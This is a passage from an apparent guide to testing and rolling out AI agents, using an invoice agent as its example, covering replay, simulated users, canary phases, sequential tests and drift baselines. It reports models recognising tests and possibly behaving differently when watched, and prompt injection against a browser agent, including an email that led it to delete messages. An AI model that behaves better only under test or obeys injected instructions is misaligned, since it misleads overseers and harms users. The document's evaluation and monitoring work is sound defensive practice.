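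The largest errors for GPT-5.4 came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can fix an environment but not people's habits. The researchers suspect that their software for generating responses differed from the live software, and they have since changed theirs.

Users' habits still affect how often a behaviour occurs. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The researchers concluded that replaying only the most recent conversations may be better. An accounts department should at least include the end of a month in its sample.

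Teams without suitable records can try public ones, with some loss of accuracy. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, for each of three models. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI conversations.

The invoice team can break down its error in the same way. If the agent held 25 of 1,000 live invoices but holds 15 when the team replays the same invoices, the restored systems probably differ from the real ones. A few of the changed decisions may be due to chance, which the team can check by running the replay twice.

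### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent that edits files and sends requests depends on far more than the conversation text. Recreating all of those dependencies may be impossible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm that the team wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues tried a compromise on about 120,000 recorded tasks in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's programming agent. A language model simulated the tools. To make its replies more realistic, the model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands that needed nothing outside the code and return the actual results.

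A second language model then tried to tell a real continuation of a task from a simulated one. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. This test measures plausibility rather than accuracy, so a wrong account balance in the right format could still pass. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use, which is better evidence that the environment works. But this result comes from an existing model and doesn't show that the method can forecast how a new one will behave.

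### How closely simulated users resemble people

Once the agent has held an invoice, the test needs somebody to play the supplier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models in this role. In the study, 451 people acted as customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, and 31 simulated users did the same tasks. Both groups dealt with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2.

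Each simulator's score, from 0 to 100, was the average of six measures: four of how it conversed, one of how often the agent succeeded with it, and one of how it rated the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with other people.

Simulated customers were more helpful than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, it wrote short messages in only 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people, and was polite in 49%, compared with 15% for people. Simulators also tended to give all their details at the start and complain less when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of people but with up to 77.8% of simulated customers. A simulated supplier might likewise send a corrected invoice at once, while a real one might ignore two emails and then insist that the buyer had agreed to the price by phone.

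The choice of simulator also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the success rate of the same agent varied from 67.0% to 75.9% with four different models playing the customer. They then chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt them. To measure the mismatch, they averaged the absolute difference between human and simulated success rates over the levels:

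mismatch = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the agent's success rate with people at level *i*, *sᵢ* is its success rate with the simulator, and *wᵢ* is the share of human attempts at that level. The mismatch for US participants was 15.1 percentage points. Overall averages would have hidden most of this mismatch, because the agent succeeded with 45.2% of these participants and averaged 50% with the simulator, a result of how the researchers had chosen the tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

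Part of the first difference may be luck. The researchers sorted tasks into levels by running each one five times, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time. The second difference is harder to explain by luck.

The mismatch was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). The agent succeeded less often with the first group too (39.4%, against 50.6%). If a company's suppliers write in several kinds of English, one simulated supplier may not represent them all.

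Better instructions may not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to rewrite a simulator's instructions, some features became more lifelike but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the conclusions hold. Paid volunteers played the customers in their study, so even the human results may differ from those for real complaints.

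### Checking and correcting a simulator

A team can check whether simulated people behave as designed before asking whether they resemble real ones. In *Calibrating the Instrument*, Degli Esposti (2026) invented an Italian town with 120 residents, 40 each with low, medium and high trust in the council. A language model received each resident's life story, but not the trust score behind it, and answered questions as that resident before and after reading a message about the water supply.

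The answers mostly followed the design. Stated trust correlated at about 0.9 with the hidden scores. An announcement of three months of interruptions lowered it by 1.65 points on a ten-point scale, while news of a street festival left it almost unchanged. Degli Esposti does not claim that real residents would respond this way. An invoice team could run the same check to see whether its "stubborn" suppliers are more stubborn than its "reasonable" ones.

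The study met its ordering criterion, one of seven, only after Degli Esposti revised the set of messages and their expected order. He had intended one message to be mildly positive, but it lowered trust by half a point. On rereading it, he decided that its vague promises were bad news, moved it down the order and added a rewritten message. His reading is reasonable, but he changed the expected answer after seeing the result, so it was no longer a known answer. A new set of messages would be a fairer test.

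*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) checked a simulator against real marketing experiments, in which a large online shop had shown two versions of an advertisement to different customers and counted the clicks. A language model imitated individual customers based on their shopping histories. In 67 experiments, the model greatly exaggerated the difference between the two versions.

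To correct the exaggeration, they first simulated a period before the experiment, when every customer saw the old advertisement and the real clicks were known. They used this to fit a curve that converts simulated behaviour into real behaviour. Then they simulated the experiment and applied the curve to the results. On 16 experiments, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77, after allowing for noise in the real measurements.

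The correction made the predicted effect sizes more accurate, but there is little evidence that the simulator could identify the better advertisement. Before correction, it predicted the right direction in 70% of the experiments. Always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57%, and a repeat of the real experiment would agree with the first only 69% of the time. The simulator also tended to predict improvements, which helped its score because most of these experiments showed improvements. Since most real effects were small, predicting "no difference" every time might also have given a small squared error.

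For the invoice agent, the first period could be last quarter's disputes. Suppose 90% of simulated suppliers accept a correction within a week, but only 60% of the real ones did. The team can fit a curve to these cases and apply it when simulating a new version of the agent's letters. This assumes that the simulator overstates acceptance equally for the new and old letters, which the team cannot check using the old disputes.

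### Models that recognise a test

As Rao and colleagues warned, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues measured three signs of recognition in GPT-5.2, comparing ordinary tests, including those for safety, programming and mathematics, with real conversations. They used methods that Joe Needham, Bronson Schoen and others had developed in 2025 and 2026.

| Sign of recognition | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
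|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, shown the whole run, classifies it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's written reasoning states that this is a test | 1.2–26.8% (safety tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how somebody will monitor or score its work | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first sign shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question, but not that it was thinking about being tested while it worked. The second and third come from the model's reasoning during the run, but miss anything it does not write down. On all three, replayed conversations stayed within a factor of 2.6 of real ones, which is a strong argument for replay.

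None of these figures alone shows that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. A second model judged that reasoning about being tested influenced decisions more often in the safety tests than in replayed conversations, but this automatic judgement relied on the first model's own account of its reasoning.

Even a moderate effect could undermine a good test result. Suppose an invoice agent makes no errors on the 90% of synthetic cases it recognises as synthetic, but fails on 5% of the rest. It would fail 0.5% of test cases overall and have a 22% chance of passing 300 in a row. After such a run, the team would conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, but it would be 5% in live work if the agent took every invoice for real.

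Whether a model recognises a test matters more for some faults than for others. A comparison tool with the wrong denominator gives the same wrong answer whether or not the model suspects a test, so synthetic cases are still good for finding implementation errors. They are weaker evidence about behaviour that depends on the model's choices, such as whether it opens the delivery record before approving a long invoice.

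The team can change one clue at a time to see whether the agent behaves differently when a case looks artificial. For example, it could take copies of real invoices with planted errors and replace only the suppliers' names with obviously invented ones. If the agent checks more carefully when the names look fake, its results on the original synthetic cases are probably better than its performance on live data will be.

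## Widening live exposure in phases

After replay, the agent works on invoices as they arrive. Its mistakes can soon cost money, so its designers start with tight limits and relax them step by step.

Suppose a firm that processes invoices for hundreds of companies wants the agent to handle all 50,000 that arrive each day. A fault that affects 0.5% of them would cause 250 failures a day. If the agent started with a random 1% of the invoices, it would handle 500 a day and get about 2.5 wrong.

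### Five ways to limit exposure

The share of traffic is only one of the limits available.

| What the firm limits | Narrow setting | Wide setting | Faults that may appear on widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% of invoices | All invoices | Tools that slow down under load |
| Permissions | Approve or hold | Also amend orders and write to suppliers | Wrong changes to records |
| Value at stake | Invoices up to $1,000 | Any amount | Errors in rules for large invoices; fraud |
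| Kinds of task | One-line invoices from known suppliers | Credit notes, foreign currency, partial deliveries | Misread documents of unfamiliar types |
| Time without review | A clerk checks within a day | A monthly sample | Errors that build on earlier errors |

These limits multiply, so if 2.5 invoices a day go wrong, each costs $400 and nobody notices for five days, the firm loses $5,000. At full traffic it would lose $500,000. Noticing within one day instead of five saves as much as cutting traffic by four fifths, and the team still sees all 500 invoices a day. A cap on the agent's total daily payments also limits the loss, even from a fault nobody predicted.

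If the firm relaxes one limit at a time, it can tell which change caused a new problem, but the process takes longer. Its plan might look like this, though it would have to choose the numbers itself before the first phase.

| Phase | What the agent may do | Gate to the next phase | Stop condition | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Read live records and file a decision that has no effect | It catches 300 confirmed overcharges without a miss | One of its actions reaches a live system | Disconnect it and reverse any action that got through |
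| Approval of each action | Prepare actions for a clerk to release | Clerks correct at most 0.1% of its proposals and catch 90% of planted errors | It proposes a change to a supplier's bank details | Clerks decide alone again and recheck what they released |
| Canary | Decide 1% of invoices, up to $1,000 each | A sequential test accepts its failure rate | The test raises an alarm, or payments reach the daily cap | Clerks take over, and the firm cancels payments still waiting |
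| Expansion | Decide 5%, then 20%, then all; larger amounts later | It passes the same test at every step | As for the canary, or lookups begin to time out | Return to the last share that passed |

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent and a clerk receive the same invoice, and only the clerk's decision takes effect. The clerk should decide before seeing the agent's answer. Otherwise some clerks will copy it, and the firm will be comparing the agent's answers with copies of them.

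The shadow phase reveals faults that depend on current conditions, such as a supplier's new layout or a lookup tool that is slow during office hours. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a shadow phase on upgrades to a simulated robot arm, some of them deliberately faulty. Tests in isolation produced about 60% of the detections and the shadow phase produced the other 40%. The isolated tests missed every case of unstable retrying, which appeared only under more realistic timing. However, these figures count detections rather than faulty upgrades, and the "live" inputs were also simulated.

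Hospitals use the same method and call it a "silent trial". The software makes predictions about current patients, but their doctors don't see the results. In 2022, Jethro Kwong and colleagues described a silent trial of a model that looks for obstructed kidneys in infants' ultrasound images. The model had ranked an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one about 90% of the time in development, but did so only 50% of the time in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team dealt with these changes, the figure was between 85% and 91% in two further sets of patients.

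A silent trial can't show whether doctors would follow the predictions or whether patients would benefit. The invoice agent's shadow run has a similar limitation. When the agent puts an invoice on hold, the test software has to return a made-up confirmation, and no supplier responds. If the agent checks the same invoice ten minutes later, it may find that the clerk has approved it. So, as with replay, the agent's first decision on each invoice is the most trustworthy evidence.

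Shadow mode can also disrupt live work. An agent that shadows all 50,000 invoices may double the number of order lookups and slow the system down for the clerks.

### Approval of each action

In the next phase, the agent prepares an action and a clerk releases or rejects it. The firm now sees the results of the agent's own proposals, such as whether the payment system accepts the agent's reason codes and how suppliers reply to its letters.

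Reviewing 50,000 proposals a day at a minute each would take 833 hours, more than 100 clerks' work. The firm can afford to review only a sample or the riskier actions. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes software that sorts an agent's proposed actions into allow, review and deny. A prohibition overrides any permission, and an action that no rule covers goes to a person. In 60,000 synthetic cases, the researchers did not observe the software wrongly allowing any action. On 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, it was more cautious than two human annotators, and a language model came closer to their decisions than the software did. Excess caution is a drawback here because every unnecessary review lengthens the queue.

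Reviewers also tire. If 0.5% of the agent's proposals are wrong, a clerk who reviews 500 a day should reject two or three, but after a week may start approving proposals without reading them. The clerk then records almost no corrections, so a bad agent can appear reliable and advance to the next phase.

The firm can measure the clerks' attention by adding known-answer cases to the queue. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. If clerks catch 60% of the planted errors and reject nine of the agent's real proposals, the agent probably made about 15 errors (9 / 0.6). This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they may well be harder.

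Requiring approval also hides what the agent would do on its own. If a clerk rejects a bad first step, testers don't see the mistakes that would have followed. Waiting for the clerk also slows the agent down, which makes it much less likely to pay twice when a supplier sends the same invoice twice within a second. That fault may not appear until the agent works alone.

### The canary, and who notices its failures

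In the canary phase, the agent's decisions take effect for the 500 invoices it handles each day. If a fault affects 0.5% of invoices, the chance of at least one failure on the first day is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%.

Noticing a failure depends on labels, which are records of the right decision. If clerks independently decide 50 of the 500 invoices each day, they have only a 22% chance of finding a failure on the first day and need 12 days to reach 95%. The firm can't rely on complaints to reveal the failures that clerks miss, because suppliers seldom complain about an overpayment.

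The percentage matters less than the number of cases. For the mid-sized company in the earlier sections, which receives 1,000 invoices a month, a 1% canary would be ten invoices, with a 5% chance of containing a failure. A 20% canary would be 200 invoices, with a 63% chance. A company of this size should probably use a larger share and limit the value of each invoice instead.

Even a large firm's canary will miss rare faults. A fault that affects one invoice in 100,000 would turn up about once in 200 days in the canary but every two days at full traffic. No reasonable schedule allows for a canary that long, so the firm has to write synthetic cases for the rare situations it can imagine and rely on payment caps for the others.

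Faults that involve two invoices are even harder to find. If the firm assigns invoices to the canary at random, the agent receives both copies of a duplicate in only one pair in 10,000 (0.01²), but at full traffic it always receives both. Assigning whole suppliers to the canary would keep the copies together, but the canary would then contain fewer suppliers and might not represent the rest well.

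A month without errors on one-line invoices from known suppliers doesn't show that the agent can handle credit notes. The firm should choose invoices at random within the permitted range and require the agent to pass again whenever that range widens. It should also have clerks process a control group of invoices from the same day. A bad scanner or a month-end rush would affect both groups, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the agent.

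### Looking at the results every day

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the team runs it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each time the team tests again on a new batch of data, it adds another chance of a false alarm. The overall rate rises to about 14% with five equally spaced tests and about 25% with 20. Repeated testing also produces false reassurance, because a team that widens exposure on the first day the results look good will often be responding to random variation.

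Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore requires repeated monitoring of a canary to use either sequential methods, which remain valid however often the team looks, or fixed operational limits. Abraham Wald developed the classic sequential method in the 1940s. Suppose the firm accepts a failure rate of 0.1% and wants an alarm if the rate is 0.5%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each checked invoice:

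- after a failure, it multiplies the score by 0.005 / 0.001 = 5;
- after a correct decision, it multiplies the score by 0.995 / 0.999 ≈ 0.996.

The score measures how much better a 0.5% failure rate explains the results than a 0.1% rate does. The firm stops the canary if the score reaches 20 and lets the agent move on if it falls to 1/20. Two failures in the first 57 invoices would stop the canary, as would three in the first 459. With no failures, the agent would move on after 747 invoices.

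If the true rate is 0.1%, each new invoice leaves the score unchanged on average, because 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995 / 0.999) = 1. A score that starts at 1 and does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false-alarm rate therefore stays below 5%, whether the firm checks the score monthly or after every invoice. By similar reasoning, an agent with a 0.5% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of ever passing.

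With a true error rate of 0.5%, the alarm goes off after about 740 checked invoices on average. If clerks check all 500 canary invoices each day, that takes a day and a half. If they check 50 a day, it takes about 15 days, during which the agent gets 37 invoices wrong. At full traffic with the same 50 daily checks, it would get about 3,700 wrong.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If one supplier's new layout causes six failures in an afternoon, the score will jump because of a single problem. Stopping is still sensible, but the result is a poor estimate of the agent's overall failure rate. Some events, such as a single unauthorised change to a supplier's bank details, should stop the canary at once, whatever the score.

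Testing one new version after another creates the same problem as repeated looks, because a bad version will eventually pass by luck. Lonkar sets a single error budget for the whole series and gives the *j*th test a share proportional to 1/*j*². With a total budget of 5%, and ignoring further divisions among measures, the first test gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, but later versions need more evidence to pass.

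### Gradual expansion

As the agent's share of invoices grows from 1% to 5%, 20% and then 100%, it faces heavier loads, rarer documents and people who adapt to it. At 1%, a dishonest supplier has little reason to study how the agent behaves. Once the agent decides on every invoice, it is worth the supplier's effort to learn that the agent approves overcharges of 0.9%.

Each step has to last long enough for errors to appear. If suppliers take three weeks to dispute a wrongly held invoice, a one-week canary will end before those disputes arrive. The firm can either wait for them or pay clerks to decide a sample of the invoices straight away. Even after full release, it makes sense for clerks to keep handling a small control group of invoices, so that the firm has current decisions to compare with the agent's.

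The agent's version should not change while its live exposure is being widened. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or memory partway through a canary is no longer the agent that passed the earlier tests. Lonkar treats each changed version as a new candidate unless a separately justified method covers the change.

### A browser agent, from pilot to general release

Anthropic's browser agent is a well-documented example of gradual release. It clicks, types and fills in forms in a user's browser. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email. In one test, the agent followed instructions in an email to delete the user's messages, supposedly for security reasons.

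Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, published in August 2025, reports tests on 123 constructed cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic then opened the agent to 1,000 subscribers. It limited exposure by blocking financial websites, asking users to confirm high-risk actions such as purchases, and seeking trusted testers whose computers held nothing sensitive.

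Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". The figure comes from a mode where the agent skips most confirmations, and he noted that the default settings kept users more involved. His objection still applies to anyone who switched that mode on.

| Step | Who could use it | Attack success in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 11.2% with safeguards |
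| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards |
| General release, 2026 | Subscribers to any paid plan | 0% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Fable 5, on a harder test |

The rates can't be read as a single trend because the tests changed. In November, Anthropic measured success by an automated attacker with 100 attempts in each environment, and said that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk. By the time Anthropic published *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the original test succeeded against its newest models, so the company replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional testers. On the new test, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 17.6% of the time with no added safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest ones available in November 2025. Safeguards that had cut the rate from 8.0% to 1.4% in the earlier test made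 almost no difference against better attacks. A gate based on the earlier test would have let the agent through with a weakness the test could not detect.

Low failure rates also add up as exposure grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the last figure would be 99%, so some situations apparently resist repeated attacks.

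Anthropic started the pilot because internal tests could not reproduce the variety of real browsing, and it now uses attacks found by monitoring real use to train its models and safeguards. Choosing testers without sensitive set-ups was prudent, but it also made them less like later users. The general release gave many more people access and, at the same time, introduced a default mode in which a classifier checks each action that users previously had to approve. The three announcements include neither a threshold fixed in advance nor the number of pilot users who suffered a successful attack, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent met a preset threshold or the company simply judged that it was ready.

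### Stopping and undoing

A rollback can restore the earlier version of a system, but it can't reverse a payment or recall a letter that has already been sent. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before the canary begins and keeping agents that take consequential actions in shadow mode or under approval for longer. The invoice firm could also, for example, hold approved payments for 24 hours before release, so that clerks who find a fault the same day can cancel the affected payments.

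The team has to test the rollback as well, because the old version may be unable to read records or memories that the new one wrote. In the robot-arm simulations, Qin and colleagues changed conditions after an upgrade had gone live, for example by adding sensor noise. Rollback restored a safe, working state in only 79.6% of attempts.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission described the causes in an October 2013 order. Knight had written new code for its order router so it could join a stock exchange programme starting that day, but a technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a software flag that had once activated an old trading function, and the eighth server still contained that function. Because of a change made years earlier, the old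 function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The router made over four million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days, but this staging did not limit exposure, because the flag came into use only when the programme opened, and then on all eight servers. A canary with a few real orders might have revealed the fault at small cost, provided that some of those orders went to the eighth server.

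The attempted rollback made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function then began to run on those too. An enforced limit on positions would have helped more. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

European law now requires limits of this kind for investment firms that use trading algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which traders know as RTS 6, requires a firm to set limits before it deploys an algorithm. These cover the number of financial instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the algorithm's positions, and the number of trading venues. The firm must do much of its testing in an environment separate from live trading, and a person named by senior management must authorise deployment.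 In the preamble, the Commission adds that the limits should be cautious and that firms should monitor a newly introduced algorithm more intensively. It also expects a "kill functionality" for withdrawing orders, and notes that this works only if the firm always knows which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

The article on controlled deployment doesn't specify how high the limits should be or when a firm may raise them, so each firm has to decide both. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities regulator, explains that firms must retest after every material change and warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change.

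Lonkar's framework quantifies that accumulation. Each time a new version becomes the standard for comparison, a test limits how far it may fall below the old standard. If the limit is one percentage point and the standard changes five times, performance could drop by five points, plus whatever tolerance applies to the current version, without any version failing its comparison. Occasional comparisons with the original version would reveal such a decline.

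### Published schemes and the evidence for them

The three schemes below use similar steps but differ in what they require of a new version and in how much they have been tested.

| Scheme | Steps | Main condition for live work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonkar | Candidate, audit-passed, canary, committed | A statistically supported improvement, no more than a set loss on protected abilities, and all mandatory checks | Computer simulation of the audit only |
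| Qi and colleagues | Tier 0: replay of known incidents; Tier 1: stress tests; Tier 2: shadow mode or limited live traffic | No repeat of serious known failures, and catastrophic events below a limit such as 0.1% | A recommendation without a trial of the whole scheme |
| Qin and colleagues | Registration, compatibility checks, sandbox, shadow mode, activation, monitoring, rollback | Compatible interfaces, permissions, behaviour and recovery | Experiments with a simulated robot arm |

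The tiers come from *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security methods. Tier 2 combines shadow mode with limited live work, although the two carry very different risks. The survey's more detailed pipeline separates them, and the invoice firm should too.

Lonkar's scheme is for agents that propose changes to their own instructions, memory or tools. In one simulated condition, a harmful change lowers the true score by 0.10, but an overgenerous grader adds 0.25, so the change appears to gain 0.15 and exceeds the required gain of 0.05. A gate that relied on this grader's scores without checking them accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten changes, while a gate that first measured the grader's error against a more reliable procedure accepted no harmful changes.

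That protection needs a lot of data. With 5,000 test observations and 5,000 grader checks for each measure, the safer gate accepted only 53–76% of the beneficial changes, depending on the grader's bias. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them. Few companies could pay people to provide 20,000 reliable judgements for every change to an agent's instructions. The simulation also stops at the audit, so it doesn't test the canary and committed states.

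Only Qin and colleagues compared releases with and without staging. They ran a sequence of six upgrade rounds 15 times. When every upgrade went live immediately, 60% of runs activated an unsafe upgrade in the final round. With the staged pipeline, no run activated an unsafe upgrade in any round. Task success was 72.9% with immediate upgrades and 67.4% with staging. This difference could be due to chance, but staging might also lower task success.

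The test design favoured the staged pipeline. The researchers built the faulty upgrades around the same four kinds of failure that their compatibility checks look for. They also compared the whole pipeline against having no checks at all, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gradual steps contributed. They estimated the effect of shadow mode alone mostly by recalculating results from recorded runs. Without shadow mode, the rate of unsafe activation rose from 0% to 6.2%, and a small set of new runs gave similar figures.

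No published study appears to compare staged and unstaged releases of language-model agents doing real work. Such a trial would be hard to justify if the agents in the unstaged group handled payments or patient care. A company could still compare two schedules, such as a one-week and a four-week canary release, across many low-risk updates and count the faults that reached full release under each.

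## Recording a behavioural baseline and detecting departures from it

Once an agent works at full volume, its designers need to notice changes in its behaviour. To do this, they record a behavioural baseline, the range of the agent's normal behaviour under stated conditions, and compare later behaviour with it. The practice isn't well established. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops had no agreed way to set a baseline, choose how large a deviation should trigger a review, or decide what to do about an anomaly.

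### What the baseline contains

The invoice team should record at least the following, separately for each kind of invoice.

| Measure | What to record | A fault that might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Shares approved, held and escalated, with the reasons | Somebody enters the wrong limit |
| Tool calls | Their number and order for each invoice | The agent stops looking up the order |
| Refusals and crashes | Share of invoices that the agent declines or abandons | A new model version refuses ordinary requests |
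| Time | Median, and the time that 95% of invoices stay under | The lookup tool starts to time out |
| Cost | The same two figures, and the daily total | The agent rereads long documents |

A baseline needs more than averages. An agent that averages 20 seconds per invoice may take about 20 seconds on every one, or 12 seconds on 95% of them and nearly three minutes on the rest. The second pattern suggests that something is timing out.

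Boston and colleagues sort such measures into quality (whether the result is right), suitability (whether the agent followed the intended process) and efficiency (how much time, money and review the result took). An agent that guesses correctly without opening the order scores well on quality and efficiency but badly on suitability.

A baseline applies only to the system that produced it, so the team should also record the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and data sources. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists places where drift can begin after release: the requests, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy. A team that had recorded only the model's name couldn't rule out the others. The team also needs to be able to link its records. Rao and colleagues describe fragmented logs as one barrier, and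 including an invoice number in every log entry would help the team join them.

### What each phase adds

Clean synthetic cases provide a record of how the agent behaves when it is known to be right, such as which tools it calls before it approves an invoice. However, a baseline from these cases can't simply be applied to live work. If half the synthetic invoices are mismatches, a sound agent holds about half the invoices, whereas in live work it might hold 4%. The agent also takes less time to read tidy synthetic documents than live ones.

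The agent's behaviour on the noisy cases varied with scan quality. In the earlier response curve, it needlessly escalated 1% of invoices scanned at 300 dots per inch and 20% of those scanned at 100. If the share of poor scans rose from 5% to 15%, and the rest were good, needless escalations would rise from about 2% to almost 4% of invoices without any change in the agent. The team should therefore keep separate figures for good and poor scans.

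Replay adds the mix of decisions on real invoices to the baseline, and shadow mode adds current timings and costs. The canary adds suppliers' replies and staff corrections, but only for the invoices the agent was allowed to handle. If the agent was limited to invoices of up to $1,000, the team has no baseline yet for larger amounts.

Each baseline should cover several weeks, including the end of a month, because OpenAI's replay study found that behaviour can vary considerably from week to week even when the model stays the same.

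### Two ways to measure a departure

A z-score expresses how far a value lies from normal, in standard deviations. Boston and colleagues compare each run with all the others:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *x* is the run's value, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the other runs. Leaving out the run being scored matters in small samples. Suppose the agent averages 20 seconds per invoice over nine days, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds between days, and then averages 40 seconds on the tenth. The leave-one-out score is 10. If the team includes the tenth day in the mean and standard deviation, the score drops to 2.7, because the outlier inflates both. With ten values, none can score above 2.85 if it is included in the mean and standard deviation used to score it.

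Boston and colleagues flag most measures at a score of 2.0 and timings at 3.0. When they compare documents within a run, usually about ten, they include the document being checked, so a timing check at 3.0 could never trigger in a run of that size.

They also flag quality only when it falls and resource use only when it rises. This avoids pointless alarms, but the invoice agent would become faster and cheaper if it stopped opening orders, so its team should also watch for drops in running time and cost.

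The number of measures also affects how often false alarms occur. With 30 independent measures and a one-sided threshold of 2.0, about half of all days would have at least one false alarm.

Z-scores work for single numbers. To compare whole distributions, the team can add up the differences between the shares in each category and halve the total:

distance = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

Here *pᵢ* is the baseline share of category *i* and *qᵢ* the recent share. Suppose the agent normally makes four tool calls on 90% of invoices, three on 5% and five on 5%. In a later week it makes four on 60%, two on 20% and six on 20%. The average is still four, but the distance is 0.40, meaning 40% of the invoices have moved to a different category. Perhaps the agent now skips a lookup on some invoices and repeats it on others.

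Two samples from an unchanged agent also differ a little by chance. The team can measure how much by calculating the distance between samples from pairs of ordinary weeks in the baseline.

### Adding up small deviations

Suppose the agent handles 500 invoices a day and normally holds 4% of them, or 20. If the invoices are independent, the daily hold rate has a standard deviation of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or 0.88 percentage points. A day with a 6% hold rate would then be 2.3 standard deviations above normal.

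An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the rate exceeds 6.6%, which means at least 34 holds in a day. At the new rate, it goes off on only about one day in four.

A cumulative sum, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954, carries evidence over from one day to the next:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

The score for day *t* is *z*ₜ, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the shift the team wants to detect. Here *k* is 1.14. On ordinary days the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero. The team investigates when the sum passes 4.

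| Day after the change | Invoices held | *z* | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 2.05 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 32 | 2.74 | 2.51 |
| 3 | 27 | 1.60 | 2.97 |
| 4 | 31 | 2.51 | 4.34 |

No day in this example reaches 34 holds, but the sum triggers an alarm on the fourth day. Its average delay is also about four days, since it grows by about 1.14 a day.

The simple daily rule performs better than this example suggests. It has a one in four chance of detecting the shift each day, so it also takes about four days on average, though sometimes ten or more. For a shift this large, the main advantage of the cumulative sum is fewer false alarms. If the agent hasn't changed, the daily rule would raise a false alarm about every 460 days, and the sum only every few decades. The team could lower the sum's alarm level to 2.5, which would cut its average delay to about three days and keep false alarms about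 as rare as the daily rule's.

The difference is larger for small changes. If the hold rate rose only to 5%, the daily rule would take about 22 days on average to detect the change. A cumulative sum with *k* = 0.57 and an alarm level of 4 would take about eight days, with roughly as many false alarms.

Real hold rates vary more than the formula assumes, because one supplier's price rise can cause a dozen holds in a day. The team should calculate the standard deviation from the baseline's daily figures. If it were 1.5 points instead of 0.88, the rise to 6% would be only 1.3 standard deviations and harder to detect.

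### Telling a changed agent from changed invoices

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. The agent may have a new fault, or suppliers may have raised their prices, in which case the agent is right to hold more invoices.

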